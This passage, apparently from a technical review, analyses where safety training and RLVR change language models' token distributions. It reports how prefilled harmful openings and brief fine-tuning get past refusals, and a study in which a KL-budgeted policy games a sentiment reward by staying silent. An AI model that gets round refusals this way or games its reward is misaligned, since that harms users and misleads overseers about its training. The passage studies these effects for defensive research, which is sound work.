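Applying the strong limit to every token was slightly safer, but the model learned less from fine-tuning on harmless tasks. The loss was small for writing database queries but severe for school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when the strong limit covered only the first five tokens. Limiting those five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, at least when the model wrote its response from the beginning.

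Some of the other results in that experiment are weaker evidence for the role of the early tokens. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of chat summaries raised the rate of harmful responses to 23.4%, and the limit on early tokens reduced it to 3.2%. But the runs with this limit also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and doing that without the limit gave 3.8%. For the harmful examples, the gradual start made no difference by itself (89.4%), though the limit was much less effective without it (29.1%).

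### Why training stops early

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to training data that rarely shows a model recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals don't begin with several sentences of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. The models in the chest puzzles had the same problem, since they tried the hammer too rarely for training to reward it.

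If this explanation is right, adding the missing examples should help, and it did. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests and built examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, together with ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. The new model diverged substantially more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model produced a harmful response 57.0% of the time and the new one 4.5%. The new model was slightly less helpful on ordinary requests, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, while the original chat model won 51.8%.

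Learning to recover in this way need not add much to the total KL divergence from the base model, because the chat model very rarely starts a harmful answer by itself. Two models could therefore have nearly the same total KL divergence from the base model even if one is more than ten times as likely to continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

A second explanation is that later tokens produce smaller gradients. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a base model can already predict most of a refusal from its beginning, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$,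 which is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5% and only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%.

They call the underlying property *autoregressive consistency*: the tendency of a model to continue in the way a text has begun. Formally, for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a position $t_c$ such that the base model satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

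Any finite response satisfies this assumption if $t_c$ is its last position, so the assumption is informative only when $t_c$ comes early. Let $C$ be an upper bound on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the model's parameters. Lyu and colleagues prove that, after $t_c$, the gradient of the next-token distribution is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Another theorem extends the argument to many training steps, provided the learning rate is low enough to keep the total change in the parameters small. It covers both fine-tuning on refusals and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

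Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that two Llama base models assigned to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues describe this as support for a softer version of the assumption, which seems fair, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. But the theorem is then of little use for these models, because at $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $C$, which holds for any next-token distribution.

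The number of later tokens is also a problem. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and 300 later tokens, the bound on their combined gradient is about $43C$, whereas a single opening token can contribute at most about $1.4C$. The bound therefore doesn't show that the opening contributes more to the gradient than the later tokens do, even in a refusal that the base model predicts almost perfectly.

The basic idea could still be right. Much of what a model learns from the later tokens of a refusal is presumably how to word refusals, which has little bearing on what it would do in the middle of a harmful answer. In that case, training would leave harmful continuations unchanged even if the later tokens produced large gradients.

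Bach and colleagues offer a third account, which they call incomplete learning. They argue that gradients weaken at later positions because later tokens depend on longer contexts, and because early tokens influence every prediction that follows. This account makes position itself the obstacle, but the recovery examples are evidence against that, since 256 of them were enough to change behaviour dozens of tokens into a response. Lyu and colleagues' gradient argument fits that result better. The model assigns a very low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so training on one produces a large gradient wherever it occurs.

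Bach and colleagues use "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the chat model, to find where learning is incomplete. They found more of these on harmful requests than on harmless ones, 45 against 30 at early positions and 35 against 25 at later ones. Base-favored tokens are a doubtful sign of unfinished training, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, which then count as base-favored. A model that had learned perfectly to begin with "I" would have base-favored tokens throughout the rest of its vocabulary. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

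Their intervention is more informative. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its response, they lowered each token's score in proportion to how much more strongly the base model preferred it than the chat model did. When the response began with a harmful four-token opening, this reduced the rate of harmful responses from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most general benchmarks moved by no more than a point or two. Because the method exaggerates differences that already exist between the two models, its success suggests that safety training had shifted the probabilities of later tokens in a useful direction, but not by enough to change what the model wrote.

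Its KL divergence from the base model was also large. It rose to about 10 at the start of the response and was still about 6 at later positions.

### Changing where the decision falls

Later methods differ in which tokens they try to change. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, first measured where a model needs correcting. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, write responses to 500 harmful examples. They then compared its next-token distributions with those of the same model under an added safety instruction. The divergence (averaged over both orders) spiked in the first 10 tokens and declined after the 30th. The model being corrected wrote these responses itself, unlike the harmful answers in the curve by Qi and colleagues.

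Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", had a higher divergence than their position alone would explain, and so did formatting marks such as the asterisks for bold text. Fu and colleagues therefore train the model on its own responses, with the version given the safety instruction as the teacher at every token. Where the two versions already agree, the model has almost nothing to learn, so the training concentrates on the tokens where they differ, without anyone having to list them.

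*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher that refuses everything by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, then lists the 50 tokens in the vocabulary that this favours most consistently. It trains the original model to match the teacher on those 50 tokens only, using 100 harmful requests. The same tokens are used at every position, so the restriction does not depend on how far into the response a token appears. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average rate of harmful responses across seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and average general capability went from 68.90 to 69.17. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmful response rate fell only slightly, from 3.75% to 3.54%.

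Unlike the full KL divergence, however, a KL sum over part of the vocabulary can be negative, and it is lowest when the model gives each selected token about 37% of the teacher's probability, rather than when the two agree. (The term $p\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the model's probability and $q$ is the teacher's, has its minimum at $p=q/e$.) A low value therefore doesn't mean that the model matches the teacher even on the selected tokens. The restriction also doesn't freeze the other tokens, whose total probability must fall when that of the selected tokens rises.

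Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so their first tokens may come long before the tokens that determine whether they refuse. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such models with four rewards. A grader checks whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. A stock refusal at the start is not enough to earn the full reward, so the rewards encourage changes to tokens throughout the reasoning. The divergence might still be concentrated, for example on one sentence that identifies the request as harmful and from which the rest follows.

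Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately add such a sentence in *ShallowDefend*. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model whenever the decision is right for the conversation and a reply follows. On five tests that spread a harmful request over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 59.9% safe replies originally, 66.3% with the new format alone and 90.4% after training. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% instead of 10.0% on one test and 54.4% instead of 30.0% on another.

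The point of greatest divergence moved with the decision. Compared with the same model using the same format before training, the trained model diverged throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision, and the two converged during the reply. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. The decision was therefore already a decisive token, and training mainly changed when the model chose each option. In a separate test, removing the decision line but keeping the assessment made the model less safe than any other change to the design.

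The curve depends heavily on the reference model. When the reference was the original model without the new format, the trained model diverged sharply from the first token and stayed far from the reference throughout, because the original model starts answering immediately. Any claim that training changed "only the first tokens" or "only the decision" is therefore relative to a reference model and a prompt.

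### Depth or coverage

"Shallow" and "deep" suggest that the important thing is how many tokens the safety training reaches, counting from the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues tested this by interrupting refusals. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short passage from a harmful answer, and had the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a different kind of further training. With harmful passages of 25 tokens, the rates of harmful continuation were:

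| Further training | Passage at the start | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| recovery from passages inside refusals | 6.5% | 2.7% |

The absolute rates may be too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted a continuation as harmful if its first 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A harmless continuation without such a phrase would also be counted as harmful. The comparison between the rows is more reliable, since they used the same test for all three models.

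The model in the second row has deep alignment in the usual sense because it learned to recover after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. Yet it was nearly five times as likely to fail when the harmful passage came after part of a refusal as when it came at the start. Coverage, meaning the range of situations in which training taught the model to recover, better explains this difference, which token depth can't account for. Coverage also explains why the third model did best on interrupted refusals.

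Both kinds of recovery training used passages of 50 tokens, and both worked less well when Lyu and colleagues lengthened the test passages to 100 tokens. When the passage came at the start of the response, the model trained on harmful openings continued harmfully 20.9% of the time, up from 3.8%, and the model trained on interrupted refusals did so 21.2% of the time, up from 6.5%. When the passage came inside a refusal, the second model's rate rose only to 5.9%.

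## Reasoning training and scattered decision points

Unlike a refusal, a solution to a mathematics problem involves decisions throughout. A model may choose a method in the first line, omit a case in the tenth, and decide near the end whether to check its arithmetic. RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, still leaves most next-token distributions almost unchanged, but those it does change are scattered through the response.

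To find the important positions, some researchers look for tokens where the model was unsure, some for tokens where training changed the probabilities, and some for tokens that alter the final answer. A token can have any one of these properties without the others.

### Entropy, divergence and decisiveness

*Entropy* measures how unsure one model is about its next token. After the text $h$, it is

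$$H(h)=-\sum_v\pi(v\mid h)\ln\pi(v\mid h),$$

which is zero when the model is certain and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. *Divergence* compares the distributions of two models after the same text, here the model before and after training. *Decisiveness* is how much the choice of token changes the probability of a correct answer.

Here are four invented choices, each between two tokens:

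| Choice | Probability of first option, before and after training | Entropy before | KL (nats) | Success after each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus", no effect of training | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 60%, 60% |
| "so" or "thus", training favours "so" | 50%, 95% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 60%, 60% |
| plus or minus sign in a simple sum | 99%, 99% | 0.06 | 0 | 80%, 0% |
| "Wait" or carrying on, after a mistake | 2%, 60% | 0.10 | 1.68 | 45%, 5% |

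A choice between synonyms can have high entropy without affecting whether the answer is correct. Training can also change such a choice without improving accuracy, for instance if the correct solutions in a batch happened to use "so" more often. The sign in the sum is decisive, but the model is already nearly certain of it and training doesn't change it. Only changing the last choice, whether to write "Wait", would improve the model. The trained model writes "Wait" 58 percentage points more often, and writing it raises the chance of success by 40 points, so accuracy from that position rises by about 23 points.

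This calculation works in general. Let $V(h)$ be the probability that the reference model reaches a correct answer if it continues from $h$. Replacing its next-token distribution at $h$ with the trained model's changes that probability by

$$\Delta(h)=\sum_a\left[\pi(a\mid h)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\right]V(ha),$$

where $ha$ is the text with token $a$ added. The change is zero if the two distributions agree or if every option is equally good. Now follow one of the trained model's responses token by token. $V$ starts at the reference model's accuracy on the prompt and ends at 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Its average change at each step is $\Delta$, so

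$$\text{accuracy}(\pi)-\text{accuracy}(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t\Delta(y_{<t})\right].$$

The formula has the same form as the chain rule for KL divergence, except that it accounts for how much each choice matters. The switch to "so" adds 0.49 nats to the KL sum, although it has no effect on accuracy.

### Testing decisiveness by resampling

Whether a token choice is decisive depends on the rest of the response, so a single next-token distribution can't show it. The direct test is to replace the token with a different one and have the model finish the response many times. The choice is decisive if the answer changes much more often than it does with the original token.

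Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, applied a version of this test to models that judge whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. In each response, they took the five positions with the highest entropy and tried the three most likely alternatives at each. They sampled ten continuations per alternative, or 150 per response. A position counted as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer. They designed the test to exclude choices such as "company" versus "company's", where the model may be unsure but the meaning is nearly the same.

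Which words were forks depended on how the model was trained on the task. In a model trained on worked explanations before RLVR, the forks were often words about the comparison itself, such as "different" and "annual". In a model trained only with RLVR, they were more often connectives such as "but" and "because".

However, Pang and colleagues did not resample from the original token as a baseline, so they could not tell whether a changed answer came from the substitution or from random sampling. Suppose a question is so hard that 35% of continuations reach a different answer whichever token comes next. Each alternative would then have a 9% chance of passing the threshold, and a position with three alternatives would count as a fork about a quarter of the time. The test also covers only high-entropy positions, so it would miss the sign in the sum.

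High entropy is also a poor guide because uncertain tokens tend to cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) studies a training method that branches a response at chosen points to explore alternatives. Branching at the tokens with the highest entropy gave a pass rate of 12.0. Forcing the branch points apart by at least 10% of the response's length raised it to 15.3, and choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences raised it to 17.3, so clustering explains only part of the problem with token entropy.

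### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by the Qwen Pilot team at Alibaba, measures divergence directly. It mainly compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with two models trained from it using different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL uses GRPO, while DAPO modifies GRPO by dropping the KL penalty and letting each update raise a token's probability further. The team sampled 32 responses from each trained model to every problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and compared the trained model with the base model at every position in those responses.

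They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead of KL. To compute it, take the average $M$ of the two distributions, then average the KL divergences from each of them to $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The JS divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds $\ln 2$. For the change from 50% "so" to 95% "so", it is 0.14.

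On the 2024 AIME problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The pattern was similar for other models, including Mistral-Small-24B, and on graduate-level science questions.

These percentages depend partly on how the team sampled. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, then computed the divergence on those. If training raises the top token from 75% to 95%, only that token remains in either model's distribution and the measured divergence is zero, though the full KL divergence is 0.14 nats. The cut-off can also exaggerate the divergence. If the top token falls from 72% to 68%, a second token remains in the trained model's distribution but not in the base model's. With only two possible tokens, the measured JS divergence is then 0.13, while the full KL divergence is only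 0.004 nats. The team repeated the measurement without the cut-off and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so the cut-off does not create the overall pattern.

On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team connects the early peak with high-level choices about how to proceed, and the late rise with formatting and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied widely around this average, with sporadic high values throughout. The token at a position didn't reliably predict divergence either. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models agreed at most of its occurrences.

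Where the models differed, the trained model usually preferred a token that the base model already considered likely. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. It was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time, so training had often changed only how strongly the model preferred it. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The team notes that these rare cases may still matter for accuracy.

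Supervised fine-tuning changed the model much more widely. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 reasoning examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Divergence was again highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout the response, and the fine-tuned model more often preferred tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison with equal data and training steps, supervised fine-tuning changed the 32B model's weights 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did.

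This contrast may come more from the training text than from the method. A model that imitates another model's reasoning has to learn that model's wording at every step, while RLVR trains a model on its own responses. Supervised fine-tuning can also produce concentrated changes, at least when it is brief, as when Qi and colleagues used it to remove a chat model's safety training.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

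The positions with high divergence need not be the ones that improve accuracy. To test whether they are, the Qwen Pilot team let two models write a response together, a method they call *cross-sampling*. In the forward direction, the base model writes most of the response:

1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If the JS divergence between them is at or below a threshold, the base model supplies the next token.
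3. If it is above the threshold, the trained model supplies the token instead.
4. The process continues until the response ends or the trained model has supplied a set number of tokens, after which the base model finishes alone.

In the reverse direction, the trained model writes most of the response and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. A supplied token is sometimes the same one the other model would have written, so the table lists the number of changed tokens separately. All position and token counts are averages per response.

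| Problems | Models and direction | Positions swapped | Tokens changed | Share of response changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL tokens into base | 75 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | base tokens into SimpleRL | 51 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO tokens into base | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | base tokens into DAPO | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
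| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL tokens into base | 26 | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | base tokens into SimpleRL | 53 | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO tokens into base | 326 | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | base tokens into DAPO | 261 | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

On the 2024 problems, changing about 38 tokens raised the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and changing about 29 in the other direction removed SimpleRL's gain. DAPO's larger gain took 280 tokens to reproduce and 173 to undo.

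Few swaps were needed to reproduce the trained model's accuracy. Enough swaps were bound to do so, because with a threshold of zero the mixed model would be the trained model. As a control, the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose much more slowly. The two models agree at most positions, so this control mainly confirms that the useful differences lie where they diverge.

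The reverse results are harder to interpret because, as the team found, most of the base model's substitutes were sensible, and many meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced. Some of the damage may therefore have come from interrupting the trained model's text with another model's wording rather than from losing better decisions. On the 2025 problems, the mixture of SimpleRL and base tokens even scored below the base model alone. Such disruption should also lower accuracy in the forward direction, so it can't explain the gains there.

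The experiment also doesn't show that each swapped token was decisive. In the forward direction, the mixed model differs from the base model only at the swapped positions, so by the accuracy formula the effects of those positions add up to the whole gain. For SimpleRL, a gain of about 17 percentage points from 38 changed tokens averages 0.4 points per token, and for DAPO the average is 0.13 points. A few tokens may have had large effects while most had almost none. The experiment cannot identify those few, but resampling at each swapped position could.

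Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps. If training had only made one good strategy more common, a few early swaps should have produced most of the gain, because the base model would have continued with that strategy. The first few swaps did help measurably, so some of their effect carried forward. But the steady rise suggests that much of what RLVR teaches is a choice the model has to make repeatedly. A large KL divergence builds up from repeated choices of this kind.

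### Sparse changes can add up

A change that affects few tokens can still have a large total KL. *Sparse but Critical* does not report a total, but its thresholds imply a minimum for the mixed model. The average $M$ is the distribution that minimises $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ over all possible $R$. Setting $R=Q$ instead gives $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which therefore cannot be smaller than the JS divergence. So

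$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

In the forward experiment with SimpleRL on the 2024 problems, the threshold was 0.03 and the trained model supplied 75 tokens per response. Each of those positions added at least 0.06 nats to the mixed model's KL from the base model, for a total of at least 4.5 nats. The other positions added nothing, because the mixed model was identical to the base model there. Over a response of roughly 1,000 tokens, that minimum averages only about 0.0045 nats per token.

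For DAPO, the threshold was 0.08 and there were 410 such positions, so the total was at least 66 nats, or about 0.02 nats per token over roughly 3,500 tokens. These minimums apply to the distributions with the 70% cut-off, from which the team sampled. The totals for the full distributions could be lower.

Both totals are far above the minimum needed for the accuracy gains. By the binary bound, raising average accuracy from 8.2% to 25% requires at least 0.13 nats, and raising it to 44% requires at least 0.46. Some of the excess must come from differences between problems, since a problem that the base model almost never solves requires more than the average suggests. Some may come from style changes that don't affect the answer. The total divergence can therefore be large even when training changes only 8% of the tokens.

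The same caution applies to the claim that RLVR only selects reasoning the base model could already produce. A solution can be rare under the base model even when each choice in it is plausible given the earlier ones. For example, if a solution depends on 20 choices and the base model makes each one half the time, it makes all 20 about once in a million attempts.

### Learning from the uncertain tokens

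Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while those with the lowest were often word endings or parts of formulas.

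They then ran RLVR with the DAPO recipe but used the training signal from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was at least as good as with all tokens, and the benefit grew with model size:

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

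Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it considerably worse. Outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-8B also did better when trained on the selected tokens, but Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing because both versions scored poorly.

A short calculation explains why uncertain tokens matter so much for training. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, the first with probability $p$, and succeeds with probability $V_1$ after the first and $V_2$ after the second. Its chance of success is $pV_1+(1-p)V_2$, and the derivative of that chance with respect to the first token's logit (its raw score) is

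$$p(1-p)(V_1-V_2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects the model's uncertainty, and $V_1-V_2$ reflects how much the choice matters. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, an equally important choice produces a training signal about 25 times weaker when the model is nearly certain. Ignoring low-entropy tokens therefore loses little of the signal, and a model trained only on those tokens has little to learn from.

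This doesn't show that high-entropy tokens are decisive. At the synonym choice, $V_1-V_2$ is zero, so there is no benefit in training the model to favour either word, however unsure it is. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens, and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that high entropy mainly reflects uncertainty and does not indicate which direction is worth exploring. Wang and colleagues tested the tokens' role by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random each choice is. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens, and raising it moderately at high-entropy tokens helped. This result fits tokens that open up several workable routes better than tokens with one right option, where extra randomness should do harm.

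Later results also suggest that training on the confident tokens can help. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that training Qwen3-4B on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy beats ordinary GRPO, averaging 65.0% against 61.6%. But their own method, which trains on every token and sets tighter limits on the low-entropy ones, averaged 67.1%. When they removed the low-entropy tokens' training signal, the average fell to 66.0%.

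Selecting tokens by divergence also gives mixed results. The Qwen Pilot team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with up to 15% more weight on tokens whose distributions had changed most in the latest update, and average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving those tokens up to 15% less weight raised it to 44.9%. Because opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment is weak evidence that a few tokens drive the improvement, though the team takes it as support for that idea.

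### How closely change follows uncertainty

If training acts mainly on uncertain tokens, their probabilities should also change most. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports this pattern in Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of RLVR. Verma had the base model answer mathematics prompts, always taking its most likely token, and measured how much training had changed each token's log-probability. The highest-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, the top 10% for 70.3% and the top 5% for 49.9%. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability was 0.95.

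The sample was small, covering 32 prompts with 64 tokens each from a single training run. The top 5% is only about 100 tokens, all from the beginning of a response, where *Sparse but Critical* found the highest average divergence. Verma also measured changes in the log-probability of single tokens, using text from the base model instead of the trained one, so the percentages aren't shares of the total KL.

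The correlation may not hold for other recipes. In *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL's changes fell mostly on tokens where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also reversed some of the base model's confident predictions. Someone who looked only at high-entropy tokens would miss those reversals. They may be especially important for KL, because making an unlikely token likely adds more divergence than making the model choose consistently between two equally likely tokens.

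### A penalty that spares uncertain tokens

An ordinary KL penalty weights each nat of divergence equally at every token position. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, argue that this restricts a model at the tokens where it most needs to change. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to $N$ digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer.

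Most of the procedure carried over to the longer numbers. The model tended to fail at a few points where it had to process the extra digit and was likely to treat the number as shorter. Vassoyan and colleagues call these *critical tokens* and define them by two of the properties above. A critical token is decisive, because the model almost never recovers from getting it wrong, and the model is much less certain about it than about the rest of its output. Decisiveness and uncertainty are also the two factors in the derivative above, so a correct reward should have the most effect at critical tokens.

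Their modified penalty multiplies the log-ratio at each position by a measure of the original model's certainty:

$$c(h)^m\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)},\qquad c(h)=1-\frac{H(h)}{H_{\max}}.$$

Here $H(h)$ is the original model's entropy, $H_{\max}$ is the entropy it would have if every token were equally likely, and $m$ sets how sharply the penalty is discounted on uncertain tokens. With this penalty, a model that had already learned seven-digit addition learned eight-digit addition substantially better than with the ordinary penalty, under which its probability of choosing the right critical tokens kept falling back toward the starting value.

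The task is far simpler than those developers train large models on, and a larger vocabulary would require a different value of $m$. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, an even choice between two tokens has a certainty of 0.77, and $m=10$ cuts its penalty to 7% of the usual amount. With 150,000 tokens, the same choice has a certainty of 0.94, and $m=10$ only cuts the penalty to 55%. Setting $m=50$ would cut it to about 5%, while a token with an entropy of 0.01 would still receive 96% of the usual penalty.

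Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the modified penalty does not help when a model is confidently wrong. A training run could also make large changes at uncertain, decisive tokens while the weighted sum stayed small, so a developer who used this penalty would need to measure the ordinary KL separately.

### Sparse change without a KL penalty

Most tokens can stay nearly unchanged even without a KL penalty. DAPO has no such penalty, and its divergence was still near zero at more than 83% of positions. Wang and colleagues also trained without one, and at the end of their run with Qwen3-14B, 86.7% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same in the trained and base models.

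The derivative above suggests that one reason is the weak training signal where the base model is nearly certain of a token, so the token's probability can stay nearly the same without anything pulling it back toward the reference model. The loss function's *clipping*, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, also contributes. The Qwen Pilot team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice using DAPO without a KL penalty, once with the usual upper clipping limit of 0.28 and once with a stricter 0.2. With the stricter limit, more positions stayed unchanged, but the largest divergences were larger.

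The changes also remained uneven with longer training. The team measured the 7B model's divergence at different points in training, using a fixed set of responses from the final version. Divergence grew throughout, but fastest at the positions where it was already highest. Qwen3-8B, which trained for nearly twice as many steps, showed a similarly sparse pattern.

A KL penalty may still make the change sparser. SimpleRL, which uses one, changed fewer positions than DAPO, which doesn't, but the two recipes also clip differently, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. The penalty can also protect tokens that RLVR would otherwise damage. When Liu and colleagues removed it from low-entropy tokens, the model began to repeat itself and its score on a programming test fell from 29.4% to 26.6%.

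## What a model does with a fixed total KL budget

Suppose a developer limits a policy's total KL divergence from the reference model in an episode and trains it to maximise reward. The policy often does best by starting a behaviour that the reference model would continue by itself, because only the start uses much of the budget. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained language models under such a budget. The models used much of it early in a conversation to establish an odd behaviour, and continuing that behaviour added almost no KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised reference model, the KL divergence from switching to near-optimal reward-seeking need not grow with each further action.

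### A teacher that stops talking

The experiment used a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy being trained wrote the teacher's lines. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

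Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per nat. When the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. So they built the limit into the network. At each token, the policy chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the policy's proposed distribution with Mixtral's until the KL divergence equaled that amount. The budget for a whole episode was 10 or 20 nats.

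The policy played a teacher and could earn reward by being kind, but it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave the empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because rewards added up over the episode, many empty replies could earn more than a few cheerful ones. For example, if a normal exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, six would fit into an episode and earn 5.4 in total. If an empty exchange took 8 tokens, 32 would fit and earn 16.

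With 20 nats, the policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent required very little further divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and again added divergence mostly when the change was first made. With 10 nats, the policy had too small a budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all of that budget to make silence more common.

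GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

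Cohen and colleagues did three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised policy can do with 10 nats, but we can't tell from the remaining runs how reliably training finds such a policy.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens, keeping the total budgets the same. This halved the average budget per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat budget and from 0.039 to 0.020 for the 10-nat budget. The share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, though it should have fallen if the average per token determined how unusual a conversation looked. They conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token.

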